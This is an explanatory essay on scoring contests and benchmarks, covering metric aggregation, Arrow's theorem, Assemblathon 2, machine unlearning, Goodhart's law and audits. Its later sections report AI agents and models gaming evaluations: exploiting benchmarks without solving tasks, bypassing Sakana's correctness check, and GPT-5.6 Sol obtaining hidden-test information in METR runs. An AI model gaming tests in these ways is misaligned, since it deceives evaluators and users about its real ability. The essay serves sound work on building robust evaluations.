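| B | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 14.1 s |

An organiser might divide B's time on each task by A's and average the ratios. B takes 10 times as long on the first task and 0.2 times as long on the second, for a mean of 5.1, so B looks about five times slower. With B as the reference, A's ratios are 0.1 and 5, for a mean of 2.55, so A looks slower. Each system looks slower when the other is the reference because a ratio can rise far above 1 but can't fall below zero, which lets one bad ratio outweigh a very good one in the mean.

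The geometric mean of $n$ times is the $n$-th root of their product, so it ranks systems in the same order as the product rule. A ranks above B whichever system is the reference, because the reference's times cancel out. But A's saving of 9 seconds on the first task counts for more than B's saving of 80 seconds on the second.

Total time is how long someone who runs each task once will wait, and it is lower for B. Someone who runs the first task $n$ times for each run of the second waits $n + 100$ seconds with A and $10n + 20$ with B, so A is faster when $n$ is at least 9. If the organisers know roughly how people will use the systems, they can weight the tasks accordingly and report a total. The geometric mean is more defensible when they don't know, or when the tasks are only a sample of many kinds of work. There is little reason to use the mean ratio unless one system is a natural reference,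 such as the one everybody uses now. AlgoPerf's performance profiles instead use the fastest entry on each workload as the reference.

### What Arrow's theorem implies

Average rank seems to avoid these problems, since it needs no units, weights or reference. But suppose A beats B on three measures out of five and B beats A on the other two. With nobody else in the contest, A leads by an average rank of 1.4 to 1.6. Then C enters:

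| Entry | Rank on measures 1–3 | Rank on measures 4 and 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads. Neither A nor B has changed, and C came last.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every difficulty of this kind. He was studying elections, but measures can take the place of voters. With three or more entries, consider any rule that uses only the rankings on each measure and always produces a consistent overall ranking. It can't satisfy all of these conditions:

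- If every measure puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the measures rank those two, so C's results can't affect it.
- No single measure settles every comparison regardless of the others.

Average rank fails the second condition. Organisers could instead put A above B whenever A wins on most measures. This rule satisfies all three conditions, but it may not produce a ranking. If three measures give the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two measures to one.

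The theorem doesn't show how often such reversals happen, and they will be rare when the measures mostly agree. It also covers only rules that ignore everything except the rankings, so it doesn't apply to a weighted sum of scores on a fixed scale. With such a sum, adding C can't change the totals of A and B, but the organisers have to say how much a point on one measure is worth in points on another. If the scores are converted to z-scores, adding C can again reverse the order of A and B, because C's results change the average and the standard deviation.

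Contest organisers can also drop the third condition, which rules out a dictator. Voters would reject this in an election, but letting one measure decide a contest is unobjectionable if that measure is close to the target.

### Assemblathon 2 and the trouble with N50

Sequencing machines can't read a genome from end to end, so they produce huge numbers of short stretches of DNA. Assembly software works out how these overlap and joins them into longer pieces called contigs. When the software can determine the order of some contigs but not the sequence between them, it links them into a longer piece with gaps, called a scaffold.

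N50 is the most popular single measure of an assembly. If the lengths of the pieces are added up from longest to shortest, the N50 is the length of the piece that takes the sum past half the total. For pieces of 80, 70, 50, 40, 30 and 20 units, the total is 290 and half is 145. The two longest add up to 150, so the N50 is 70.

If the software wrongly joins the pieces of 50 and 40, the pieces become 90, 80, 70, 30 and 20. The total is still 290, but the two longest now add up to 170, so the N50 rises to 80 even though the assembly is worse. Throwing away the four shortest of the original pieces also raises the N50 to 80, because the remaining total is 150 and the longest piece covers more than half of it. A variant called NG50 uses half the estimated size of the genome instead of half the assembly, which prevents throwing pieces away from raising the score. It doesn't prevent a wrong join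 from doing so, since the size of the genome stays the same.

Bradnam, Fass and colleagues (2013), in *Assemblathon 2*, describe a contest that tried to do better. In all, 21 teams submitted 43 assemblies for three animals: a budgerigar, a cichlid fish and a boa constrictor. Nobody knew the true genomes, so the organisers checked the assemblies against other laboratory evidence. They calculated about 100 measures and chose ten for the ranking:

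| Quality | Key measures |
|---|---|
| Length of the pieces | NG50 of the scaffolds; NG50 of the contigs; amount of sequence in scaffolds at least as long as an average gene |
| Gene content | Number found of 458 genes that nearly all animals, plants and fungi share |
| Agreement with DNA that the organisers sequenced separately | Share of that DNA the assembly covers; share of the assembly it confirms; whether pairs of short markers lie the right distance apart |
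| Agreement with optical maps, which show where an enzyme cuts the DNA | Amount that matches strictly; amount that matches at all |
| Errors and continuity | A score from software that looks for mistakes and breaks the assembly where it finds them |

For the fish, the organisers had no separately sequenced DNA and used seven measures. They combined the measures in two ways, by averaging ranks and by adding z-scores, which give more credit for an exceptional result than ranks do. They also removed each measure in turn and recalculated the z-scores.

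The bird results depended heavily on these choices. The BCM-HGSC team's assembly came first among the competing entries by z-scores and the Allpaths team's came second, but by average rank they swapped places. BCM-HGSC would also have lost first place if the organisers had left out any one of three measures. Of the 14 bird assemblies, including a few that teams submitted outside the competition, 6 came first or joint first on at least one measure.

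The snake assemblies had a much clearer winner. An assembly by the SGA team came first by either method, and it stayed first whichever measure the organisers removed. It led on only one of the ten measures and came seventh on another, and seven different assemblies led on at least one. It won because it did well on nearly every measure, which a contest with separate tracks would have hidden.

A setting inside one measure could also affect the overall order. BCM-HGSC's competing bird assembly filled some gaps with data from a machine that made more errors. A second assembly, which the team submitted outside the competition, left those gaps as unknown letters. Filling the gaps made the contigs longer but lowered the overall score, because the software that compared the assemblies with known DNA penalized wrong letters but not unknown ones. Bradnam and colleagues think a different setting would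 probably have reversed the order of the two assemblies.

The ten measures had equal weights, but they didn't capture ten separate qualities. Across the bird and snake assemblies, the correlation was 0.84 between the two measures of coverage and confirmation, 0.85 between the two optical map measures, and 0.88 between the marker test and the amount of gene-sized sequence. An assembly that did well on one measure in a pair usually got credit for nearly the same thing twice. In the fish, however, the correlation between the optical map measures was only 0.21, so organisers can't safely merge two measures just because they agreed in an earlier contest.

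N50 correlated strongly with the final score for all three animals, and for the fish and the snake, the assembly with the highest N50 came first overall. Part of that agreement was inevitable, because two of the key measures are versions of N50. However, the Ray team's snake assembly came ninth by N50 but first for both coverage and confirmation. The team's bird assembly had the third-lowest NG50, yet its gene-sized scaffolds added up to 99.2% of the estimated genome, so someone looking for genes could still have used it.

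### The unlearning contest's product

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of some training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports on a 2023 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The contest ran on Kaggle and drew 1,121 teams. The organisers had trained a network to guess people's age group from photographs of their faces, and imagined that some of these people had asked for their data to be deleted. Each team wrote a program to alter the network so that it would behave as if it had never been trained on those people's photographs, which made up about 2% of the training data.

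The target had three parts: forget the photographs, stay accurate, and take far less time than retraining. The organisers turned the last part into a threshold. A program had to finish 512 runs within eight hours, or about 56 seconds per run, and going faster earned nothing. They combined the other two parts in a product:

$$\text{score} = F \times \frac{R_u}{R_r} \times \frac{T_u}{T_r}.$$

$F$ is forgetting quality, $R$ is accuracy on the training photographs that were not deleted, and $T$ is accuracy on new photographs. The subscript $u$ stands for the altered network and $r$ for a network retrained from scratch without the deleted photographs.

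To measure $F$, the scoring program took each deleted photograph and compared the confidence of 512 altered networks in the right answer with that of 512 retrained ones. It tried many simple rules for telling the two groups apart and kept the most successful. If that rule mistakes a share $a$ of one group for the other and a share $b$ the other way round, then, apart from a small correction,

$$\varepsilon = \max\left(\ln\frac{1-a}{b},\; \ln\frac{1-b}{a}\right).$$

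A low $\varepsilon$ means the altered networks are hard to distinguish from networks that never saw the photograph. If the best rule for telling them apart is wrong 40% of the time in both directions, $\varepsilon$ is 0.41. If it is wrong 20% of the time, $\varepsilon$ is 1.39. The scoring program sorted the values into bins 0.5 wide and halved the points from each bin to the next higher one, so a photograph with the second value earns a quarter as many points as one with the first. $F$ is the average number of points over all the deleted photographs.

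As with SPL, the score for robot navigation, two very different programs can get the same product. The figures here are invented:

| Program | Forgetting quality | Accuracy ratio, kept photographs | Accuracy ratio, new photographs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

A company under a court order to delete the data might choose X. A company that gets a few deletion requests every month would probably choose Y, since it can't give up a tenth of its accuracy.

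The real entries differed in the same way. Sebastian Oleszko's method, which reset 99% of the network's weights and then retrained it briefly, had the best forgetting quality but lost the most from the accuracy ratios. Two other leading methods did well on the kept photographs but less well on new ones, and another did the reverse. SCRUB, an older method that the organisers tested for comparison, stayed accurate but forgot poorly. The final score shows none of these differences, although the organisers published the separate results afterwards.

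The product also hid differences within each of its parts. Accuracy was the unweighted share of correct answers, and one age group was by far the most common, so a program could damage the network's performance on rare age groups without lowering its score much. While repairing the network, one leading method gave photographs from the most common group 20 times as much weight as the others. Forgetting quality was also an average. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the worst-forgotten photograph instead, but worried that this would be too pessimistic, and many methods looked alike in the worst case. That is a sensible reason in a contest, but a good average doesn't help a person whose photograph still influences the network.

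Other scores average the differences in accuracy between the altered and retrained networks on the deleted, kept and new photographs. An altered network that is more accurate than the retrained one loses points under these scores, but it gains points under the contest's product because the formula doesn't cap the ratios at 1. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have hardly discussed which way of combining the parts is better.

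They also tried the methods on a second dataset of handwritten characters. Oleszko's method, with its original settings, was by far the best there. Its loss of accuracy had counted against it in the contest, but a company with a different model might care more that the method works without adjustment.

### Medical imaging contests and their ranking rules

Few organisers explain their choices as fully. *Is the winner really the best?* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) examined 150 biomedical imaging challenges held up to the end of 2016, with 549 tasks in total. The tasks used 97 different metrics, about half of which appeared in only one task. For 77% of the tasks, the organisers gave no justification for their metrics. In tasks that ranked entries by several metrics, organisers used ten different methods to reach the final rank, and for 8% of these tasks they didn't say which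 method they used.

To find out how much such choices matter, Maier-Hein and colleagues recalculated the rankings for 56 tasks from 2015 in which programs had to outline something in a medical image, such as an organ or a tumour. One common metric, the Hausdorff distance, is the largest distance from any point on either the program's outline or the reference outline to the other outline. A variant ignores the most distant 5% of points. In one task, the program that ranked last of ten by the original metric ranked first by the variant.

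For example, suppose program A follows the edge of a tumour to within 1 mm but also marks a tiny speck 40 mm away, while program B is 5 mm off all the way round. The original metric gives A 40 mm and B 5 mm, so B wins. The variant excludes the speck, which cuts A's score to about 1 mm and puts it ahead. A surgeon would notice the speck and disregard it, but software that aims a beam of radiation might not. The organisers have to decide which use they care about before they choose the metric.

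They must also combine the results for different patients, even when they use only one metric. Suppose two programs get these scores, where 1 is perfect:

| Program | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.33 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 1.67 |

B wins by the mean, while A wins by the median and by average rank. In some of the 2015 tasks, nearly every team changed position when Maier-Hein and colleagues changed how they combined results across patients.

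They recommend taking the mean first and ranking afterwards, because rankings made this way changed less when they drew new random samples of the test patients. This stability doesn't show that the mean is closer to what doctors need, although it may be here, since a program that fails badly on one patient in three is dangerous. Even with the mean, the original winner reliably kept first place under resampling in only 21% of the tasks using the Dice score, which measures how much two outlines overlap, 11% using the Hausdorff distance, and 9% using its variant.

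Organisers also need a rule for missing results. In the GMDS contest, for example, a team could leave out a fifth of the datasets. If the organisers of the 2015 tasks had averaged only the results they received, 25% of the 419 programs that didn't win could have come first by leaving out their poorest results. In 9% of the tasks, every team could have come first this way. Some metrics, such as distances, have no worst possible score to give a missing result. In that case, organisers can rank the programs for each patient and put any program with a missing result last for that patient.

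The survey is old, and its authors had already begun to change the practice it describes. For its 2018 contests, MICCAI, a leading conference on medical imaging, required organisers to provide at least 90% of 40 listed details about their design. Each of the 16 proposals included at least 98%, compared with a median of 53% for the earlier tasks.

### A single metric or a profile

Escalante and colleagues would avoid most of these problems by not combining measures. They want a contest to express its primary question in one objective metric, and they call it "generally unwise" to merge several. If organisers force different questions into one score, teams may work on whichever part earns the most points, or settle for mediocre results on all of them. They make an exception for targets that really have several parts, such as accuracy together with speed or memory use, and advise weighting those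 parts carefully.

When a challenge has several primary questions, one suggestion is to run separate tracks. The M5 forecasting contest had one track for the most accurate single forecast and another for estimating how uncertain the forecasts were. The tracks used the same data but different metrics, so a team could specialise in either. To encourage methods that do well on every track, organisers can pay extra for winning several. In one version, a team gets $x$ for winning one track and $2x$ for winning two, and the amount grows exponentially after that. But two specialists who each won one track would also receive $2x$ in total, so organisers of a two-track contest need to offer more than $2x$ for winning both if they want to reward an all-rounder.

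Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, prefer to publish a profile. They propose a standing test for methods that model systems changing over time, such as the flow of a fluid. Each method gets twelve scores:

- two for forecasting from clean data
- four for removing noise and forecasting from noisy data
- four for forecasting from very little data
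- two for handling conditions that differ from those in the training data

Most of the scores compare the true values $x$ with a method's values $\hat{x}$ like this:

$$E = 100\left(1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert}{\lVert x\rVert}\right).$$

A perfect match scores 100, and a method that outputs only zeros scores 0. If the true values are 3 and 4 and the method gives 3 and 3, the error has length 1 and the true values have length 5, so the score is 80. An answer worse than all zeros gets a negative score. Forecasts of chaotic systems inevitably drift from the truth, so for the distant future Kutz and colleagues compare the overall pattern of fluctuations rather than the exact values. They liken short-term forecasts to weather and long-term forecasts to climate, and a method can be good at one and poor at the other.

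They show the twelve scores on a radar plot. They accept that anyone can average the scores, but the scores have no lower limit, so one very low score can outweigh many good ones. A method that gets 80 on eleven tests and −800 on the twelfth averages about 7. A method that gets 10 on every test, which is hardly better than guessing zeros, averages 10 and ranks higher. Treating every negative score as zero would give the first method an average of 73.

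*Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (Wyder, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to two standard mathematical systems and reports that it revealed the strengths and limitations of different methods. The paper also announces a contest on real sea surface temperatures with hidden test data.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different purposes. Escalante and colleagues are advising organisers who must award a prize and need teams to know what to aim at. Kutz and colleagues want researchers to report honestly what a new method can and can't do, and they don't want journals to reject a new idea because a method developed over twenty years scores higher. A profile serves that purpose well. In a prize contest, it would leave the organisers to choose a winner after seeing the results, when any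 choice of weights could look like favouritism. It would also let many teams claim victory, since seven snake assemblies could each have been advertised as a first-place entry.

For a prize, the easiest rule to defend is often to set thresholds on all but one measure and rank the entries that pass by the remaining one. The hospital can explain why a program that misses 40% of drug names is unusable, but it would struggle to explain why one point on drug names is worth 1.3 points on noisy recordings. If the measures trade off against one another, a weighted sum on a fixed scale is better, provided the organisers test it with different weights on a few baseline entries before the contest opens. If small changes to the weights keep reordering those entries, the winner will probably depend on the weights too.

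However, thresholds can exclude valuable entries. In Assemblathon 2, the organisers excluded assemblies smaller than a quarter of the expected genome from the detailed analysis. The PRICE team's snake assembly covered only about 10% of the genome because the team chose to assemble only the regions likely to contain genes. It still contained 332 of 438 core genes, more for its size than any other entry. A separate track for finding genes would have tested it fairly. The organisers published its results anyway, so a biologist who only needed genes could still find it.

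## Testing the score against cheating before and during the contest

However organisers combine their measures, when many people compete, some entries will score higher than they deserve, either through luck or because somebody found a weakness in the scoring rule. The two problems need different remedies, so it helps to know how much luck affects scores when nobody cheats.

### How far the winner's score exaggerates

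Suppose an entry's score $M$ is its true quality $G$ plus random noise. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use this model for the simplest form of the law. Let quality and noise be independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0. An entry that scores $m$ then has an expected quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}\, m,$$

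where $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_N$ are the standard deviations of quality and noise. If both are 1, the expected quality is half the score.

The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6, but its expected quality is only 2.3.

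| Entries | Winner's score | Winner's expected quality | Quality of the truly best entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The exaggeration grows with the number of entries, but the winner's real quality does too, so the exaggeration is no reason to keep a contest small. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form of Goodhart's law the easiest to beat, because one can "just use Bayes", which here means halving every score. This gives a fair estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change the ranking. To improve the ranking, organisers need new information, such as scores for the top 20 entries on fresh data.

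The calculation also depends on the noise being normal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of strong selection depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. Suppose a fault in the scoring program adds 10 points to 5 of the 1,000 entries at random. One of those five will almost certainly win, with a score of about 11.6 and an expected quality of 0.8. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

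Scoring entries again on fresh data helps organisers tell luck from a fault in the scoring. A lucky winner's score falls from 4.6 to about 2.3, while an entry that triggers the fault gets its 10 points again. The organisers will therefore discover the fault only if they look at how the entry earned its score.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four variants of Goodhart's law. In a hypothetical contest for customer service chatbots, the score is the share of conversations where the customer never asks for a human.

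| Variant | What goes wrong | In the chatbot contest | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for luck | The winner happened to get easy customers | Score the leaders again with new customers |
| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal for ordinary entries but not for extreme ones | At the very top are bots so tiresome that customers give up | Inspect the highest scores by hand |
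| Causal | The organisers act on something that goes with success but doesn't cause it | They notice that good conversations end with thanks, and tell every team to make its bot prompt for thanks | Test whether the change helps customers |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals works on the measure | A team makes the request for a human hard to find | Attack the rule before entrants do |

The variants often occur together. For example, a company that tests many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publishes the best is deliberately exploiting luck.

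Deliberate gaming belongs to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and a prize encourages it. Manheim and Garrabrant call the result a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred the snakes for the reward. Before the reward, nobody had a reason to breed cobras, so a count of dead ones might have been a fair measure. Similarly, a scoring rule can look fair when contest organisers test it on old entries, because the people who wrote those entries weren't trying to beat it.

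### What entrants neglect

Even an entrant who never looks for a weakness will work on what the score counts. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, examined what this means for pay. One of their examples is a teacher who teaches basic skills, which exams measure, as well as curiosity and creative thinking, which exams don't. Let $B_1$ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and $B_2$ the value of a little more on the unmeasured ones. For each extra unit of effort on basic skills, the teacher withdraws $d$ units from the rest. The best bonus rate for exam results is then

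$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - d\,B_2}{1 + r\,\sigma^2 k},$$

where $r$ is the teacher's dislike of risk, $\sigma^2$ is the amount of luck in the results, and $k$ is how quickly extra work on basic skills becomes a burden.

If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and $d$ is 0.5, the best bonus is half of what it would be with the same denominator and no loss of other teaching. If the unmeasured skills are worth twice as much, the best bonus is zero, even when the exam measures basic skills perfectly. If teaching one kind of skill makes the other easier to teach, $d$ is negative and the bonus should be larger. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her classes answers to the state tests to improve her own rating.

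If a contest for hospital software scores only accuracy, entrants will put less effort into clear documentation, and probably even less if the prize is bigger. Organisers can set a minimum standard for the neglected part or reduce the prize. They can also take that part out of the contest and pay for it separately, as the Vesuvius organisers did when they hired people to trace the layers of papyrus. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend that firms put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

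Their formula assumes that pay rises steadily with results, but a contest pays only its winners, and many entrants care more about reputation than money. An organiser can therefore use it to work out which way a prize pushes people, but not how large the prize should be.

### Scoring entries that should fail

The cheapest protection is to score some control entries before the contest opens. OpenProblems, a platform for comparing methods on biological problems, makes this part of proposing a task. OpenProblems asks for positive controls, which should get the best possible score, and negative controls, such as random or naive methods. A fuller set for most contests would be:

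| Control entry | Expected result | What a surprise would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Empty output | The lowest score | The rule gives credit for doing nothing |
| Random output | The level of chance | The task is easier to guess than it looks |
| The best fixed output | Close to chance | One vague answer fits many items, as in the prompt-recovery contest |
| A perfect answer | The highest score | The answer key or the scoring program is wrong |
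| A perfect answer with one serious mistake added | A clearly lower score | The rule overlooks mistakes that matter |
| An entry that tries to cheat | The lowest score, and an alert | The entry can influence its own score |

Testing an empty entry would have exposed a fault in τ-bench, which tests AI agents on customer service. In some of its airline tasks, the customer wants something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the scoring program checks that the booking records haven't changed. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while one based on GPT-4o, a capable model at the time, passed 35%.

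Tasks with forbidden requests are worth including because a good agent has to know when to refuse, but the scoring rule couldn't distinguish a refusal from silence. One fix is to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical permitted one and give credit only when the agent handles both correctly. The silent agent would then score zero on every pair.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues drew on their experience to write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. τ-bench failed this part because an agent could pass without knowing anything about airline tickets. The second is outcome validity, which means that the scoring program reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. The third covers reporting, such as whether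 the designers publish baselines and admit known weaknesses.

When they applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found problems of task validity in seven, problems of outcome validity in seven, and gaps in the reporting of all ten. The benchmarks were chosen partly for their popularity, so seven in ten is not an estimate for benchmarks in general. The faults were of several kinds:

| Benchmark | Kind of fault | Effect on scores |
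|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Credit for inaction | Up to 38 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (software jobs) | Agents could reach the tests that scored them | 100% was possible without doing any job |
| KernelBench (fast code for graphics processors) | The tests varied too few features of the input | Share of correct programs about 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | Loose text matching and an AI judge that nobody had checked | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
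| OSWorld, browser tasks | Real websites changed after the benchmark came out | One agent's score 28 points too low |

The last row shows that faults can also make entries look worse than they are. Even small faults can distort rankings. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which agents' wrong patches passed the SWE-bench Verified tests on 5.2% of tasks, and they report that 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were incorrect.

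Zhu and colleagues also repaired CVE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether agents can attack websites with known security holes, while it was being developed. Its scoring program had counted signs of an attempted attack as proof that the attack worked, and a mistake in the set-up offered a shortcut. The repairs removed an exaggeration of 33 percentage points from the scores. Zhu and colleagues noticed the shortcut because agents kept passing one kind of task in trial runs. They recommend looking for such oddities in general, such as agents failing only the easy tasks, which may be impossible, or passing only the hard ones, which may have a shortcut.

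### Paying people to attack the rule

Control entries catch the weaknesses that the organisers can think of. To find others, the organisers can give outsiders the rules and the scoring program for two weeks and pay them for each distinct way they find to score well without doing the task. After each repair, the organisers should score the control entries again, since a repair can introduce a new fault.

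The payment for reporting a weakness must be large enough that contestants would rather report it than use it to win. Suppose first prize is $50,000, and someone who finds a weakness expects a 20% chance of winning with it undetected. Keeping quiet is then worth about $10,000 to that person, so a $500 reward won't persuade them to report it. The organisers can pay more, use attackers who are barred from entering, or make detection more likely by announcing that they will read the winners' code.

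AI agents can now do much of this testing. R&D World reports that researchers at Berkeley audited eight of the most influential benchmarks for AI agents with an agent built to exploit them. The agent scored 100% on five and roughly 100% on a sixth without solving a single task. The researchers blame a general failure to isolate the agent under test, which could reach things that only the scorer should control. Organisers can reduce this risk by running the entry on one machine and copying only its finished output to a second machine, which holds the tests and answers.

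The audit shows that a cheat could have scored highly, but it doesn't show that any published score came from cheating. Evidence of actual cheating comes from people who read submissions. GSO is a benchmark on which models try to make software run faster. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, by GSO's maintainers, reports a growing number of cases in which leading models exploited the evaluation instead of improving the code. These cases arose on realistic tasks that a model could have solved honestly, unlike the contradictory tasks that an earlier test, ImpossibleBench, used to see whether models would cheat.

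### Hidden tests and limited feedback

Entrants can also learn too much from the leaderboard. A team that submits many versions of a program can pick the luckiest. If 200 equally good versions are each right on 80% of 1,000 items and make independent mistakes, the highest score will be about 3.5 percentage points too high.

Escalante and colleagues recommend two phases. During development, teams may submit many times and see their results on a public leaderboard. Each team then makes a single final submission, and the organisers score it on fresh data and keep the result secret until the end. Escalante and colleagues believe that overfitting to the leaderboard has largely disappeared since contests adopted this design. They also mention the Ladder, a technique for the development phase that essentially rounds the scores teams see. If the leaderboard shows scores to the nearest two points,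 a team can't tell 80.2 from 80.7 and has less reason to pursue such a small gain.

The gap between public and private scores is useful evidence. If most teams lose about one point in the final phase and one team loses eight, the organisers should find out why.

Using fresh data keeps entrants from knowing the answers in advance, but it doesn't fix a flawed scoring rule. An entry that does nothing would pass the airline tasks with forbidden requests just as easily if the tasks were secret. Hiding the tests also does little good if the entry can access them while it runs.

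### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write and repeatedly improve kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor. Sakana claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. A script compared each kernel's results with those of the standard version and timed both.

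Part of the speed came from a fault in the evaluation code. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes Sakana's statement that a memory fault let the system avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. The system had also found weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised and promised to revise its results.

Nobody needs to have intended this. The system generated many kernels and kept those with the best scores, so it was bound to keep any that benefited from a fault. This resembles the 1,000 entries above, five of which triggered a fault by accident, except that a program can generate more entries from the winners.

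In a follow-up that September, Sakana's researchers ran a newer system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13 times (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). When they excluded the tasks with known weaknesses, the average fell to 1.49. Less than a quarter of the apparent gain remained, although the excluded tasks may have contained some real improvements. Individual kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. The weaknesses included slow baselines, which any competent program would beat, and outputs that hardly varied with the input, so that a wrong program could look right.

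Organisers can catch the most extreme cases with a calculation. If a task requires reading 3 gigabytes of data and the processor can read 3,000 gigabytes a second, a correct kernel needs at least a millisecond, so a recorded time of a tenth of a millisecond must be a mistake. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of its own benchmark, includes a guide to checking whether claimed speeds make sense, along with better tasks and tests.

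### Agreeing beforehand how the rule may change

Sakana could correct its own paper, but contest organisers who discover a fault halfway through have teams that relied on the old rule. If they change it, the leading team may suspect that they did so to remove it from first place. They can avoid much of this by publishing the procedure for changes before the contest opens:

- **Who decides.** A small panel with no stake in any entry.
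- **What justifies a change.** A wrong answer key, for example, or a control entry with a score it shouldn't have. Dislike of the leader's method is not enough.
- **Who hears about it.** Everyone, at the same time, with at least a week to adapt.
- **What happens to earlier results.** The organisers score every entry again and publish the old and new results side by side.
- **When changes stop.** After a fixed date, they may only remove faulty items, and must remove them for all teams.

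A new version number helps keep outsiders from comparing scores under the old rule with scores under the new one. Organisers may also leave one setting open until the end, as in the dog-image contest, if they say so at the start and allow appeals.

### Auditing the winners

Before announcing the result, organisers should rerun the leading entries themselves, read the code, and ask each team to explain how its entry works. It's sensible to also read a few randomly chosen lower-ranked entries to see how common cheating is and whether the automatic checks miss any.

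Automatic detectors can shorten the work, but they shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. Suppose 100 of 2,000 runs involve cheating, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 3% of the honest runs. It would flag 90 dishonest runs and 57 honest ones, so nearly four in ten accusations would be false.

An audit can correct a result without discarding all of it. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) re-examined kernels from Sakana's published archive of about 30,000. For each of 59 problems, the researchers started with the fastest kernel that had passed as correct. If a review classified it as gaming, or found that it merely called standard code, they rejected it and moved to the next fastest, until a kernel passed or none remained.

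### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's time horizon is a case where the treatment of cheating determined almost the whole result. METR gives an AI model software tasks that take people anywhere from minutes to a day or so, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. If $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, the curve has roughly the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

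where $b$ is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With $h$ at 10 hours and $b$ at 1, a model would complete 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

In June 2026 METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about hidden tests or about the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

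| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An invented example shows how the three estimates can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. It succeeds honestly on two, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the organisers leave those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few runs can change the estimate a lot. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval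 in the second row.

The ranking also depends on how cheating is scored. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls below that if cheating counts as failure and probably above it otherwise.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the goal is to measure work that a user can rely on, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success overstates ability, because the model might not have been able to solve the task honestly. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may depend partly on the test. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals. OpenAI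 supplied some of those results and had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

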